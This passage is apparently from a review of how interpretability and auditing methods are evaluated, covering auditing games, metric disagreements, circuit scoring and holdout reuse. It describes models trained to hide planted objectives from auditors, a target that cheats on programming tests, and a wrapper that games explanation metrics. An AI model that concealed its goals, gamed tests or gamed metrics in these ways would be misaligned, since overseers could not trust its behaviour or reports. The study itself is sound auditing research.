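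When the copies stated their true rules, asking them for an explanation worked at least as well as any tool. When they stated false rules or none, gradient-based tools raised the agent's accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. Sparse autoencoders, circuit tracing and the logit lens, which translates a middle layer's activations into words, did not reliably help. Their output mostly reflected the information in the input, whether or not the rule used it.

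The design prevents a tool from getting credit for information that a simple question would have revealed. Zhong and colleagues proved a limit on how much a tool can add:

largest possible gain in accuracy ≤ √(I / 2)

Here I is the information about a new decision that the tool's output adds to the example decisions, the explanation and the new input. If a true explanation determines every decision, I is 0 and no tool can help.

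### An auditing game, step by step

Unlike the agent in *Pando*, which knew what kind of rule to look for, the auditors in an auditing game have to discover what is wrong with a model without being told what to expect. Marks and colleagues ran such a game in 2025 with four human teams. The model's hidden objective was to get high scores from the reward model, which rates answers during training, and the researchers also trained the model to conceal this objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found it. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that sparse autoencoders were among the techniques available.

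Human auditors can't play again once they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues replaced them with an AI auditor, which can start afresh each time, and ran the game as follows:

1. **Plant a behaviour.** The researchers fine-tune Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to have one of 14 behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. They train it either on conversations that demonstrate the behaviour or on documents that describe it.
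2. **Train the model to conceal it.** An automated system tries to extract confessions, and another model rewrites the successful ones to remove the revealing parts. The target then learns to imitate the rewritten answers. In a stricter version, it also learns to avoid the original confessions.
3. **Investigate.** The auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, knows that the target has a planted behaviour but not which one. It can chat with the target, change its instructions and, in most conditions, use one extra tool. It stops after writing 25,000 words and word fragments.
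4. **Guess.** The auditor lists ten possible behaviours.
5. **Mark the guesses.** A separate model, which knows the answer, counts the audit as a success if any of the ten matches.

Two ways to plant each behaviour and two ways to conceal it gave 56 targets. The auditor investigated each target 16 times with each set of tools. The table shows some of the results.

| What the auditor had besides chat | Success rate |
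|---|---|
| Raw text for the target to continue, written by a helper model | 58.0% |
| Conversations in which the target writes the user's message, set up by a helper | 53.2% |
| Opening words for the target's answers, chosen by a helper | 51.6% |
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Conversations from an existing auditing program, Petri | 30.9% |
| Changes to activations meant to make the target more honest | 22.3% |

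The three best methods need no access to the model's internals. One target gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. The auditor rarely discovered this by chatting with the target. But when the target had to write the user's side of a conversation, it invented users who claimed to work at Anthropic. The auditor followed this up and found the favouritism in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts on the targets with the milder concealment training.

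Sparse autoencoders helped in some cases. For one target that was sceptical of AI regulation, they raised the number of successful audits from 1 to 8 out of 16, although three other tools reached 14 or 15. On average, the five tools that read or changed activations raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of targets, but lowered it by 3 to 4 percentage points on targets with the stricter concealment training.

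A tool can score low even when it gives the auditor useful evidence. One target cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed the tests without solving the problem. Its sparse autoencoder features pointed to the format of programming competitions, but the auditor asked generic questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. The honesty intervention did more harm, because it often led targets to admit to faults they didn't have, and the auditor wasted time investigating them. The auditor was Haiku 4.5, a small model well behind the best ones now, so a stronger auditor might make better use of the same tools.

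The standard for success is also lenient. An auditor with ten guesses doesn't have to know which is right, and it only has to identify what the target does, not the internal mechanism behind it.

### Traces left by fine-tuning

A tool might succeed in these games by detecting the fine-tuning itself. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran the original and fine-tuned versions of a model on 10,000 random web texts. At each of the first five positions in a text, they calculated the average difference in activations:

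δ = average of (fine-tuned activation − original activation)

They then translated δ into words, and also added it to the fine-tuned model's activations to see what the model would write. One model had learned a preference for cats from training only on sequences of numbers. Its δ translated into words such as "cat", "tiger" and "kitty", although the web texts had nothing to do with cats. With δ added, the model responded to a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist with something about "cozy cat coffee".

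An AI agent that had these results and could ask the models five questions identified the general purpose of the fine-tuning for 91% of 33 model organisms. The best agent without the results did so for 39%, even with 50 questions. Identifying the details was harder, and the agent with the results scored at least 4 out of 5 for only 30% of the organisms.

Minder and colleagues think the traces are a form of overfitting. If every training text is about baking, a model can improve its predictions by representing baking all the time. When they removed the difference along δ, the fine-tuned models got worse at predicting the fine-tuning texts, and two of the three models tested got better at predicting ordinary text. Broad training, such as the kind that turns a text predictor into a chatbot, left few or no traces. An auditor who relies on these traces may therefore do well on model organisms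 but learn little about a model that developed an unwanted behavior during ordinary training.

### The same behaviour, planted in different ways

Szablewski and colleagues tested how much the planting method matters. They made 61 small models, each with one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions. They planted the quirks with seven training methods and adjusted the methods so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often.

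Answers from activation oracles led to the right quirk 41.1% of the time. The researchers then trained new models on the quirky models' outputs, which is called distillation. The new models showed the quirks about as often as their teachers, but the oracles' success rate fell to 16.3%. It was 5.6% when the teacher had learned its quirk through preference training, in which a model learns to favour one of two answers. A possible reason for the drop is that the new models never saw the oddly written texts used to train some of their teachers.

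The most realistic method, which worked the quirk into the data for a stage of the model's original training, also produced some of the models that were hardest to interpret. Shuffling the order of the training data made little difference, so random variation in training probably doesn't explain these results, though the researchers checked this only for the cake quirk.

Minder and colleagues found that mixing unrelated text into the fine-tuning data greatly weakened the traces, but this did not reliably make the test harder. In eight comparisons by Szablewski and colleagues, mixing clearly lowered the oracles' success in two, clearly raised it in two and changed it little in the other four. A tool's score on one model organism is therefore a poor guide to its score on another with the same behaviour, let alone on a model that nobody fine-tuned to have a quirk.

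These findings help explain why tools that worked in auditing games didn't help with the naturally occurring behaviours in CHIVE. Karvonen and colleagues point out that a planted quirk often shows up as a concept that doesn't belong in the conversation. For example, if a model is hiding a secret word, its activations may represent that word when nothing in the prompt relates to it. A natural mistake is usually a response to something in the prompt, such as the parameter names max and min, so nothing looks out of place.

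### Planted causes as a minimum test

Easy tests can still be useful. Zhong and colleagues argue that a tool that struggles to find a simple planted rule is unlikely to solve the harder problem of auditing a real model. Gupta and colleagues make a similar argument about methods that fail to recover circuits in their tiny networks. On this view, failing the test counts heavily against a tool, although passing it is only a first step.

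The argument assumes that planting a cause makes it easier to find. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, give a reason to doubt this for some tools. They examined 80 of the *Pando* models that had learned no explanation and found that fine-tuning had damaged their general abilities. The models wrote worse answers in ordinary conversation, and a judge could often distinguish their reasoning from the original model's.

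The researchers planted the same rules again using preference training, which damaged the models less. The logit lens tended to improve most on the models whose general abilities had recovered most. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that the logit lens did badly in the original test partly because the models were damaged. A failure therefore counts against a tool only if the model organism still works normally in other respects.

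Wang and colleagues propose to limit the damage by averaging the weights of the two models:

new weights = (1 − q) × original weights + q × fine-tuned weights

The model has the full planted behaviour and all the damage at q = 1, and neither at q = 0. Values in between can preserve much of the behaviour with less damage. Testing a tool on several such models, with the behaviour planted in different ways, would make a pass or a failure more informative.

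### Published explanations as an answer key

When a model has no planted cause, researchers sometimes treat other people's published explanations as the correct answers. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, built an agent from Claude Opus 4.1 to explain circuits that human researchers had already analysed. The agent received a list of each circuit's components and some example prompts. It proposed what each component did, ran experiments such as activation patching, revised its proposals and grouped components with similar functions. GPT-5 then matched the agent's descriptions to the published ones.

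The agent looked competitive on the six tasks, although it rarely matched the human explanations perfectly. But a simpler system did about as well, even though Claude wrote its descriptions from a fixed set of results and ran no experiments of its own. Haklay and colleagues examined more closely what the scores were measuring.

Claude had already memorised at least one of the answers. When asked about the circuit for the sentences about Mary and John, it listed individual attention heads and their functions from memory. The problem was easy to miss because Claude hadn't mentioned recognising the task during the analysis, and most of its descriptions didn't use the published terms. On another task, which involves tracking which object is in which box, Claude didn't report knowing the paper but could guess an algorithm much like the published one.

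To find out whether the agent used its experiments at all, the researchers mixed scrambled results into the real ones:

result shown = (1 − α) × real result + α × scrambled result

When the noise level α was above 0.7, performance on the sentences about Mary and John fell sharply, so memory alone can't explain the agent's success. Smaller amounts of noise made little difference, perhaps because the agent fell back on what it remembered or because the real pattern was still visible through the noise.

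Some of the published answers were doubtful too. Earlier researchers had labelled one head in Pythia-160M a "previous-token" head, meaning it attends to the word or word fragment just before the current one. The agent's experiments didn't consistently support the label. Haklay and colleagues checked 150 texts and found that the head attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases. The label may still be partly right, because 42% is probably far above chance and the label came from a specific task rather than general text. But scoring agents against it as the full answer would penalise a more accurate description.

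### Swapping components instead of matching labels

Haklay and colleagues propose a measure that needs no published answers. If two attention heads do the same job, replacing one head's weights with the other's should hardly change the model's output. They make two separate swaps for each pair, one of the weights that determine where a head looks (KQ) and one of the weights that determine what it copies (OV). The distance between heads is the average effect of the two swaps:

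distance = ½ (√JSD for the KQ swap + √JSD for the OV swap)

JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities for the next word have moved. It is 0 if they haven't changed.

A good grouping puts heads close to others in their own group and far from the rest. For each head, let a be its average distance to the others in its group, and b its average distance to the nearest other group. The head's score, known as a silhouette score, is:

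s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

If a is 0.1 and b is 0.4, the score is 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.75. A negative score means that the head is closer to another group than to its own. The researchers averaged these scores over all the heads in a circuit:

| Task | Random groups | Published groups | Agent's groups, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 |
| Mary and John, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
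| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Objects in boxes | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 |

The published groups scored better than random ones on every task, which is some evidence that the measure detects shared functions. But the published groups for the coloured-objects task scored barely above zero, so either those groups are poor or the measure misses what their members have in common. Groupings that scored better tended to agree more with the published ones, except on Pythia-160M, where there was almost no relationship.

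The measure scores only how the agent groups the heads. If the agent grouped them perfectly but gave every group the wrong description, the score would be just as high. Two heads that barely affect the output would also seem interchangeable, whatever their functions, because swapping their weights would change little. Researchers could find out how often heads with different functions seem interchangeable by testing the measure on networks with planted circuits, where they know which heads have the same function.

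## When metrics disagree about the same explanation

Most explanations have no planted cause to check them against, so researchers score them with metrics instead. There are many metrics, and the same explanation can score well on one and badly on another.

### Three scores for one explanation

Suppose a model reads a film review and outputs the probability that the review is positive. An explanation might highlight a few words or give every word a number, called an attribution, for how much it contributed. Shanklin and colleagues compare three established ways to score such explanations. Below, s(x) is the probability the model assigns to its prediction when given the full text x, and R is the set of highlighted words.

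sufficiency = s(x) − s(only the words in R)

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without the words in R)

infidelity = average of (predicted change − actual change)²

A good explanation has a low sufficiency score, meaning the highlighted words alone keep the probability high, and a high comprehensiveness score, meaning the probability falls without those words. It also has low infidelity. To measure infidelity, the researcher alters the text in many ways, each time adding up the attributions of the altered words to get a predicted change and comparing it with the actual change.

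Now suppose the review contains the words "brilliant" and "moving". The probability is 0.9 if a review contains either word or both, and 0.1 if it contains neither.

| Words highlighted | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| "brilliant" | 0.9 − 0.9 = 0 | 0.9 − 0.9 = 0 |
| "brilliant" and "moving" | 0.9 − 0.9 = 0 | 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 |

Highlighting only "brilliant" scores perfectly on sufficiency but is worthless on comprehensiveness, because "moving" is enough to keep the model's output at 0.9 when "brilliant" is removed. If the model needed both words to reach 0.9, the same highlight would score 0.8 on both metrics, which is terrible for sufficiency and excellent for comprehensiveness.

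The two scores can also rank a pair of explanations in opposite orders. Suppose the review also contains "fun", which adds 0.05 whatever the other words are, so the full text gets 0.95. Highlighting "brilliant" gives a sufficiency of 0.05 and highlighting "fun" gives 0.80. Lower is better, so "brilliant" scores much better on sufficiency. But deleting "brilliant" changes nothing and deleting "fun" lowers the output by 0.05, so "fun" scores better on comprehensiveness.

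Infidelity depends on which alterations the researcher tries. The table goes back to the review without "fun" and shows the infidelity of three attributions.

| Credit for "brilliant" and "moving" | Deleting one word at a time | Deleting each word, then both |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0 | 0.32 | 0.21 |
| 0.4 and 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0.21 |

For example, an attribution of 0.4 to each word predicts a fall of 0.4 when one word is deleted. The actual fall is 0, so the squared error is 0.16. If the researcher deletes only one word at a time, an attribution of 0 to both words gets the best possible score. Deleting both words together as well shows that this attribution is wrong.

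### What an explanation claims

Shanklin and colleagues rebuilt eight metrics from the same three parts. The first is the set of comparisons, the altered inputs that the researcher runs the model on. The second is the rule for which responses count in the explanation's favour, which depends on what the explanation is supposed to claim. The third is the method for combining the results into one number, usually an average but sometimes a correlation.

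The highlight on "brilliant" could mean that the word is enough for the prediction, which sufficiency tests, or that the prediction depends on the word, which comprehensiveness tests. In the example, the word is enough but the prediction doesn't depend on it, so both scores are right. They seem to conflict only because nobody has said what the highlight means.

Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the eight metrics share a standard, the model's outputs on altered inputs, but differ in the claim they test against it. They considered two other sources of disagreement and concluded that neither fits these metrics. One is that researchers hold rival ideas of faithfulness, for instance that the model's internal computation has to run through the explanation. The other is that the metrics all measure the same quantity with different errors.

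This is convincing for those eight, but the paper covered only metrics that compare a fixed model's outputs, so it could hardly have found a dispute about internal computation. Ambiguous claims also can't explain every bad result. In the Berlin and London test by Zaman and Srivastava, the scores did badly even though there was little doubt about what each explanation claimed.

### Choosing a metric for a refusal letter

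If metrics test different claims, the explanation's purpose should help decide between them. Shanklin and colleagues try this on US credit-refusal notices, using a procedure that researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed for choosing which reasons to give.

The procedure compares the applicant's predicted risk with that of a reference applicant whom the bank would approve. It switches the reference applicant's factors to the applicant's values one at a time and records how much each switch changes the predicted risk. A factor's Shapley value is its average effect over every possible order of switching. The notice lists the factors with the largest Shapley values.

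The notice should tell a refused applicant where the application fell short, so the reference applicant should be someone who only just qualified. One of the methods in the official interpretation also uses applicants at or slightly above the passing score. The Wells Fargo procedure allows this, but the researchers illustrated it with a much stronger profile, at the favourable 75th percentile on every input. Compared with that profile, a factor could be listed as a principal reason even if the applicant already met the bank's standard on it.

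Deciding what to do is harder when factors interact. In an example from the paper, a short credit history and heavy use of available credit add 4 to the risk score, but only when they occur together. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit applications add 2.5.

| Factor | Shapley value | Fall in risk score if only this factor is corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 3 | 3 |
| Recent credit applications | 2.5 | 2.5 |
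| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| Heavy use of available credit | 2 | 4 |

A notice with two reasons would list missed payments and recent applications, but correcting either of the other factors would help the applicant more. If the bank had the wrong figure for credit use, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

That counts against the Shapley ranking, but ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone also has a problem. Suppose a penalty applies if either of two factors is bad, and both are. Correcting one leaves the penalty in place, so neither factor gets any credit, just as with "brilliant" and "moving". The disclosure rules don't specify how to divide a joint effect. The purpose of the notice therefore narrows the choice of reference applicant a good deal but doesn't settle how to treat interactions. A lender who uses either ranking should at least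 be able to identify the applicants it would mislead.

### Testing the metrics themselves

A metric can also be a poor test of the claim it is meant to test. Chan, Kong and Liang (2022), in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, proposed an early check, which they called diagnosticity. It is the probability that a metric gives the better score to the more faithful of two explanations:

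diagnosticity = P(metric scores u above v, given that u is more faithful than v)

One study had no way to know which explanations were faithful, so it paired explanations from established methods with random ones and assumed that the non-random ones were better. It tested two models on three datasets, with 8,000 pairs for each combination. Comprehensiveness rated the non-random explanation higher about 76% of the time, and sufficiency about 74%. A metric that checks only whether deleting the top word changes the predicted class did so 8% to 10% of the time, far below the 50% expected from guessing, because most of its comparisons were ties, which counted as failures.

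Chan and colleagues recommended comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which also required little compute. But the test was easy for these metrics. One of the established methods rates each word by how far the probability falls when that word is deleted, and comprehensiveness rewards explanations whose top words have that effect. A metric can therefore do well here because it shares a method's assumption, even if the assumption is wrong. Random explanations are also a low bar, yet comprehensiveness failed to rank the other explanation above the random one in about a quarter of the pairs. Zaman and Srivastava later used altered models to make the test much harder.

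Researchers can also compare metrics with each other. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes work by Tomsett and colleagues in which several popular metrics correlated only weakly. The explanation method that came first on one metric was often last on another, and some results depended heavily on settings that the metrics' inventors had not documented. In an extreme example, Chan and colleagues used four methods to explain a model's verdict on the sentence "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well". The methods that ranked first and last on sufficiency swapped places when ranked by the share of words that had to be removed before the verdict changed.

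*Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) describes a similar test for chains of thought. The researchers sample several chains for each question, score them on one metric and train the model towards the higher-scoring ones. They then score the trained model on other metrics. If the metrics measured the same thing, training on one should raise scores on the others. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis that includes this work, concludes that current metrics capture different notions of faithfulness. It recommends working out what each metric measures and where it fails, rather than looking for a single universal score.

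### Raising the score and leaving the explanation alone

Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, found a way to raise a score that should worry anyone who relies on one. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness both require running the model on mutilated text, which looks nothing like a normal review. The researchers trained a detector to spot the difference and wrapped it around the model:

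1. If the text is an ordinary review, pass it to the model and return the usual prediction.
2. If the text consists only of highlighted words, return a probability of 1 for the original prediction.
3. If the highlighted words are missing, return a probability of 0 for it.

On ordinary reviews, the wrapped model normally gives the same predictions and the same explanations as before. Its accuracy on the film reviews did not change. Its comprehensiveness did:

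| Source of the highlighted words | Original model | Wrapped model |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.18 | 0.89 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 |
| LIME, which fits a simple model around one input | 0.38 | 0.82 |
| Random choice | 0.01 | 0.65 |

Random words on the wrapped model beat every real method on the original one.

The scores correctly reflect that deleting the highlighted words sends the wrapped model's probability towards 0, even if the words were chosen at random. But they measure how the model treats damaged text, and the person reading the explanation wants to know how it treats intact reviews. The experiment proves that a bad explanation can get a high score, but not that scores are inflated for ordinary models, which have no detector. The risk is greatest when someone gains from a high score, as when a bank chooses both its model and the metric it reports to a regulator.

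Hsia and colleagues also beat EVAL-X, a metric designed to catch a different trick, in which an explanation merely encodes the answer. In an extreme case, it might highlight a full stop for every positive review and a comma for every negative one. EVAL-X uses a separate model trained on randomly masked reviews. Such an explanation should be useless to that model. The researchers took the predicted label and highlighted the ten words in the review most typical of it, without looking at how the original model had reached its prediction. From those words, the separate model still got 83.7% of the reviews right, compared with 92.5% for the original model on full text, which was close enough to pass.

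### Scores for circuits

The score for a circuit depends on similar choices. For the sentences about Mary and John, researchers disable everything outside the circuit and measure how much of the difference between the scores for the right and wrong names survives:

performance recovered = circuit's difference / full model's difference × 100%

The original study of this circuit reported a score of 87%. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) repeated the measurement with small, reasonable changes to the method. Cutting individual connections instead of whole components gave much higher scores. When they cut connections only at the word positions the circuit specifies, the median score was well over 100%. Replacing activations with those from another prompt instead of an average lowered the scores, as did ignoring word positions. Some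 combinations gave scores below 0%, meaning the circuit favoured the wrong name.

Even the order of the arithmetic can change the score. Suppose the full model's differences on two sentences are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Averaging the differences first gives 2.5 / 2.5, or 100%. Calculating each sentence's percentage first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. The original study averaged first, and the other order would have given substantially higher scores. The percentages for individual sentences varied widely, and a few were in the tens of thousands.

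Some of these choices have a right answer. Miller and colleagues argue that if a researcher describes a circuit as a set of connections, the test should cut connections. Makou and colleagues took the connections shared by all their circuits for the copying task and measured how accuracy changed when the components involved also kept their other outgoing connections. Accuracy rose by 22 to 85 percentage points, depending on the model. A researcher who tested the circuit this way would credit it with accuracy that comes from connections outside it.

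Other choices, such as how to replace a connection's activation, change what a metric measures. Miller and colleagues studied the small compiled network that calculates what fraction of the letters so far are x. One of its connections carries only the position of each letter, which is the same for every input of that length. The connection seems essential when its activation is replaced with zeros, which destroys this information, but irrelevant when the replacement comes from another input, which changes nothing. Earlier researchers had counted the connection as part of the correct circuit, then tested three circuit-finding methods that used or approximated the second kind of replacement, and all three fell short. When Miller and colleagues also used that kind of replacement to define the correct circuit, all three methods recovered it perfectly.

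This fits Shanklin and colleagues' account well, although they wrote about highlighted words, not circuits. Whether the circuit should include the position information depends on whether tracking position is part of the task, which a faithfulness score can't show. The evidence comes from small models, but it would be surprising if the choice mattered less in larger ones, which have more components to cut and more ways to cut them.

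The way researchers compare circuits can also create agreement. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, extracted circuits from two versions of a model trained to predict steps in formal proofs. The two circuits seemed to share most of their top ten attention heads. But many heads had tied scores, and a fixed rule determined which of them were included. When Sheng and Fu broke the ties at random, the overlap fell sharply.

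### One task, 15,840 analyses

Miller and colleagues mostly varied how they scored a given circuit. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Ajay Mahale varied seven choices together, including how to find the circuit, what to replace activations with, which metric to use and how large a drop in performance to allow. Every option came from published software. The model was GPT-2 small, and the task again used the sentences about Mary and John.

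The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document their general logic, and a circuit is one kind of evidence they might file. Mahale wrote a fixed rule that turned each circuit into a short statement of whether the behaviour sits mainly in the early, middle or late layers and how many components it involves. The filing isn't worth much if two competent analysts would file different statements about the same model.

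Of the 15,840 analyses, 7,561 produced a statement. In the rest, no circuit met the threshold. The main result is the chance that two analyses picked at random give different statements:

flip rate = 1 − Σ n(n − 1) / N(N − 1)

Here N is the number of analyses that gave a statement, n is the number that gave a particular one, and the sum runs over all the statements. The flip rate was 73.2%. The most common statement, from 41.1% of the analyses, placed the behaviour in the early layers and spread it over many components. The next most common, from 28.5%, contradicted it by placing the behaviour in the late layers and in few components. Fixing the metric lowered the flip rate more than fixing any other single choice, but only to 59.4%.

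The 73.2% depends on which analyses gave a statement. Nearly all those that used comprehensiveness did, while 78% of those that used sufficiency did not, so comprehensiveness accounts for just over half of the total. The figure also depends heavily on circuit size. Comparing only circuits with the same number of connections reduced the flip rate to 27.5%. The rate for random circuits of equal size was higher, at 42.3%, so the methods were finding something real about the model.

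But the 27.5% average makes the results for smaller circuits look better than they are. All circuits of 5,000 connections or more led to the same statement, and so did random circuits that large, because they touch every component. For circuits of up to 2,000 connections, the flip rate ranged from 34% to 58%. Between 500 and 2,000 connections, random circuits agreed more often than the discovered ones.

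The study is strong evidence that a single published analysis of this kind should not go into a legal filing without a check on the alternatives. It is weaker evidence about circuit research in general, because it covers one small model and one task. Mahale has planned a repeat on a second model but not yet run it. Options that appear in published software also aren't necessarily equally good. A regulator could rule out the weaker ones and fix several choices at once, but the paper reports only what happens when one choice is fixed. Most researchers also care less about which layers a circuit occupies than about what its parts do, such as detecting the repeated name, and two analysts could agree on what the parts do but still file different statements.

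### Different circuits, one mechanism?

Makou and colleagues give the most serious reply to results like Mahale's. They argue that a method can pick any of several circuits that do the same job. Networks contain redundant pathways, so small differences in the data can determine which one a method keeps.

Besides comparing diagrams, the researchers took connections that appeared only in circuits for words of a particular frequency and added them to the connections shared by all the circuits. The accuracy gain from these supposedly specialised connections was 81% to 97% as large on other words as on the words they came from. In all but the smallest models, the connections found in at least three of the five conditions closed at least 99% of the gap between the fully shared connections and the complete circuits.

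To check that their test could detect a difference, the researchers also built a case where there was one. They trained small networks on a task with two rules. After one cue, the network had to copy a word from the prompt, and after another it had to recall a memorised answer. In six networks, separate ablations confirmed that the two rules relied on different components. In these networks, the connections specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other, and the circuits for the two rules overlapped much less than repeated circuits for the same rule.

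Mahale's answer to this reply uses the individual sentences that each circuit gets right. Pairs of circuits agreed on 60.3% of them, but two circuits will agree fairly often by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

It was 0.015, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Mahale concludes that the circuits are not interchangeable.

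The circuits' disagreement is weaker evidence of different mechanisms than it appears. The smallest circuits were right only about 51% of the time, so their disagreements may show only that they barely do the task. The largest were right about 95% of the time. Two such circuits would agree on 90.5% of sentences even if their errors were unrelated (0.95² + 0.05²), and the observed figure was about 92%. Makou and colleagues found agreement of 78% to 93% in their larger models and treated it as support for a shared mechanism. Much of the apparent conflict therefore comes from using different statistics, kappa and percentage agreement. Accurate circuits with a low kappa fail on different sentences, but they may still get the other sentences right in the same way.

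The reply doesn't fully answer Mahale either, because Makou and colleagues mainly changed the words and kept the method the same, while Mahale changed the method. Their evidence comes from one family of models and two simple tasks, copying and subject–verb agreement, and their tests could miss differences between word positions or inside a component. To find out whether Mahale's circuits share a mechanism, someone would need to run the same transfer tests on those that perform the task well. Even if they do, a regulator who receives "early layers" from one analyst and "late layers" from another would still need statements that describe what the circuits have in common.

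### When metrics agree

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* recommends scoring an explanation on several different metrics and reporting any disagreements. Agreement between metrics is weaker evidence when they share the same errors.

Suppose half of all explanations are faithful and every faithful one passes both of two metrics. Each metric wrongly passes 20% of the unfaithful ones. An explanation that passes one metric has an 83% chance of being faithful (0.5 / 0.6). If the two metrics' errors are independent, passing both raises this to 96% (0.5 / 0.52). If their errors are always the same, it stays at 83%.

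Sufficiency and comprehensiveness test different claims, but both rely on the assumption that a model's response to damaged text shows how it handles ordinary text. The wrapper exploited that assumption. On a set of yes/no reading questions, with words highlighted by integrated gradients, it improved comprehensiveness from 0.03 to 0.73 and sufficiency by 0.25 without changing the explanations.

A bank could get the same false reassurance by accident. The Wells Fargo procedure groups related inputs into factors before scoring them. If our bank put income and postcode into one factor called "financial circumstances", replacing that factor with an approved applicant's values would reverse the refusal, and keeping only that factor would preserve it. Sufficiency, comprehensiveness and infidelity could all be close to perfect for a model that never uses income. Changing the postcode alone would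 reveal this, but adding more metrics that replace both inputs together would not.

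## Keeping holdout data untouched

A score can mislead even when the metric is sound, because researchers rarely test only one explanation. They look at the result, revise the explanation and test it again on the same data, and each attempt is another chance to score well by luck.

### Why reuse spoils a test

Suppose the bank's engineers write 20 worthless explanations of its refusals, and each has a 5% chance of passing a test by luck. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one passes is:

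1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64

An engineer who reports only the one that passed will put the risk of a false result at 5%, when it was 64%.

Luck inflates scores in the same way. An explanation no better than a coin toss gets about 50 of 100 yes-or-no predictions right, give or take 5. The best of 100 such explanations will get about 62 or 63 right. It will get only about 50 right on 100 fresh cases, because its higher score came from luck.

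If the engineers wrote all the candidate explanations in advance, they can correct for testing several by dividing the 5% threshold by the number of candidates. A single explanation needs 59 right out of 100 to pass at the 5% level, while the best of 100 explanations needs 67. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) calls on statisticians to develop methods for testing many hypotheses at once when researchers screen thousands of neurons for a circuit. Without a correction, such a screen could produce false positives, as the scan of the dead salmon did.

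The simple correction fails when each new candidate depends on how the earlier ones scored, because there is no fixed list to count. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) showed that it can fail badly even when the analyst seems careful. They generated 20,000 records and put half of them in a holdout. Each record had 10,000 random attributes and a random yes/no label, so nothing in the data could predict the labels.

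The simulated analyst looked for attributes that correlated with the label in the training half. It kept an attribute only if the correlation had the same direction in the holdout and was larger than a typical chance result in both sets. It then combined 500 of these attributes into one classifier, which scored over 63% on the holdout although its true accuracy was 50%.

A rough calculation explains the 63%. About one attribute in 20 passes both checks by luck, which leaves roughly 500. Their chance correlations with the holdout labels average about 0.015, so each attribute is nearly useless alone, but the classifier combines them. Its expected accuracy on the holdout is Φ(0.015 × √500) ≈ 0.63, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The analyst had used the holdout only to confirm each attribute, but that was enough to inflate the classifier's score on it. Cross-validation, which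 rotates the same data through training and testing, would not have helped if the analyst had used it to check the attributes.

### A protocol for testing an explanation

The bank's engineers could avoid this problem with the following procedure:

1. **Divide the data before looking at it.** Use a development set to form and revise explanations, a selection set to choose between finished candidates, and a final test set only once.
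2. **Split by source or template.** Put all the applications from one person, or all the sentences built from one template, in the same set.
3. **Fix the rules.** Write down the metric, the threshold for a pass and the reasons for excluding a case before scoring anything on the final set.
4. **Record every candidate.** Report how many explanations were tried and what each one scored, including the failures.
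5. **Run the final test once.** Report the result for the chosen explanation, whatever it is.
6. **Retire the final set if its result leads to a change.** It can become development data, but the revised explanation needs a new final set.

Eftekharizadeh's study of the expert's cue used a split of this kind.

Splitting by source matters because an explanation can score well just by fitting near-duplicates that appear in both the development data and the final cases. Suppose 40% of the final cases have a near-copy in the development data. A worthless explanation that fits those copies perfectly and is right half the time on the rest would score 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 70%. This could easily happen with the sentences about Mary and John, which researchers usually generate from templates. A random split would put the same sentence, with different names, in both sets.

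But splitting by source leaves fewer independent cases. The programming tasks in the benchmark SWE-bench come from only 12 software projects, so a final set of three whole projects could contain hundreds of tasks and still provide little evidence about performance on another project.

Asiaee gives a simple formula for the size of a final set when the cases are independent and the score lies between 0 and 1. To estimate the average to within ε, with a chance of error no greater than δ, it is enough to have:

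n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

For a margin of 5 percentage points and a 5% chance of error, the formula gives 738 cases. It is cautious, so a smaller set will often be enough.

Published work often falls short of this protocol. Barez and colleagues list cherry-picking among the field's problems, because papers often report results on selected examples, narrow samples or capabilities that suit the method. Careful data splitting also matters when AI agents run the experiments. *Mechanist* (2026) tests whether such agents can design and run experiments on the claims of 16 interpretability papers without seeing the papers. It grades them partly on whether they keep training, validation and test data separate.

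### New examples and new kinds of input

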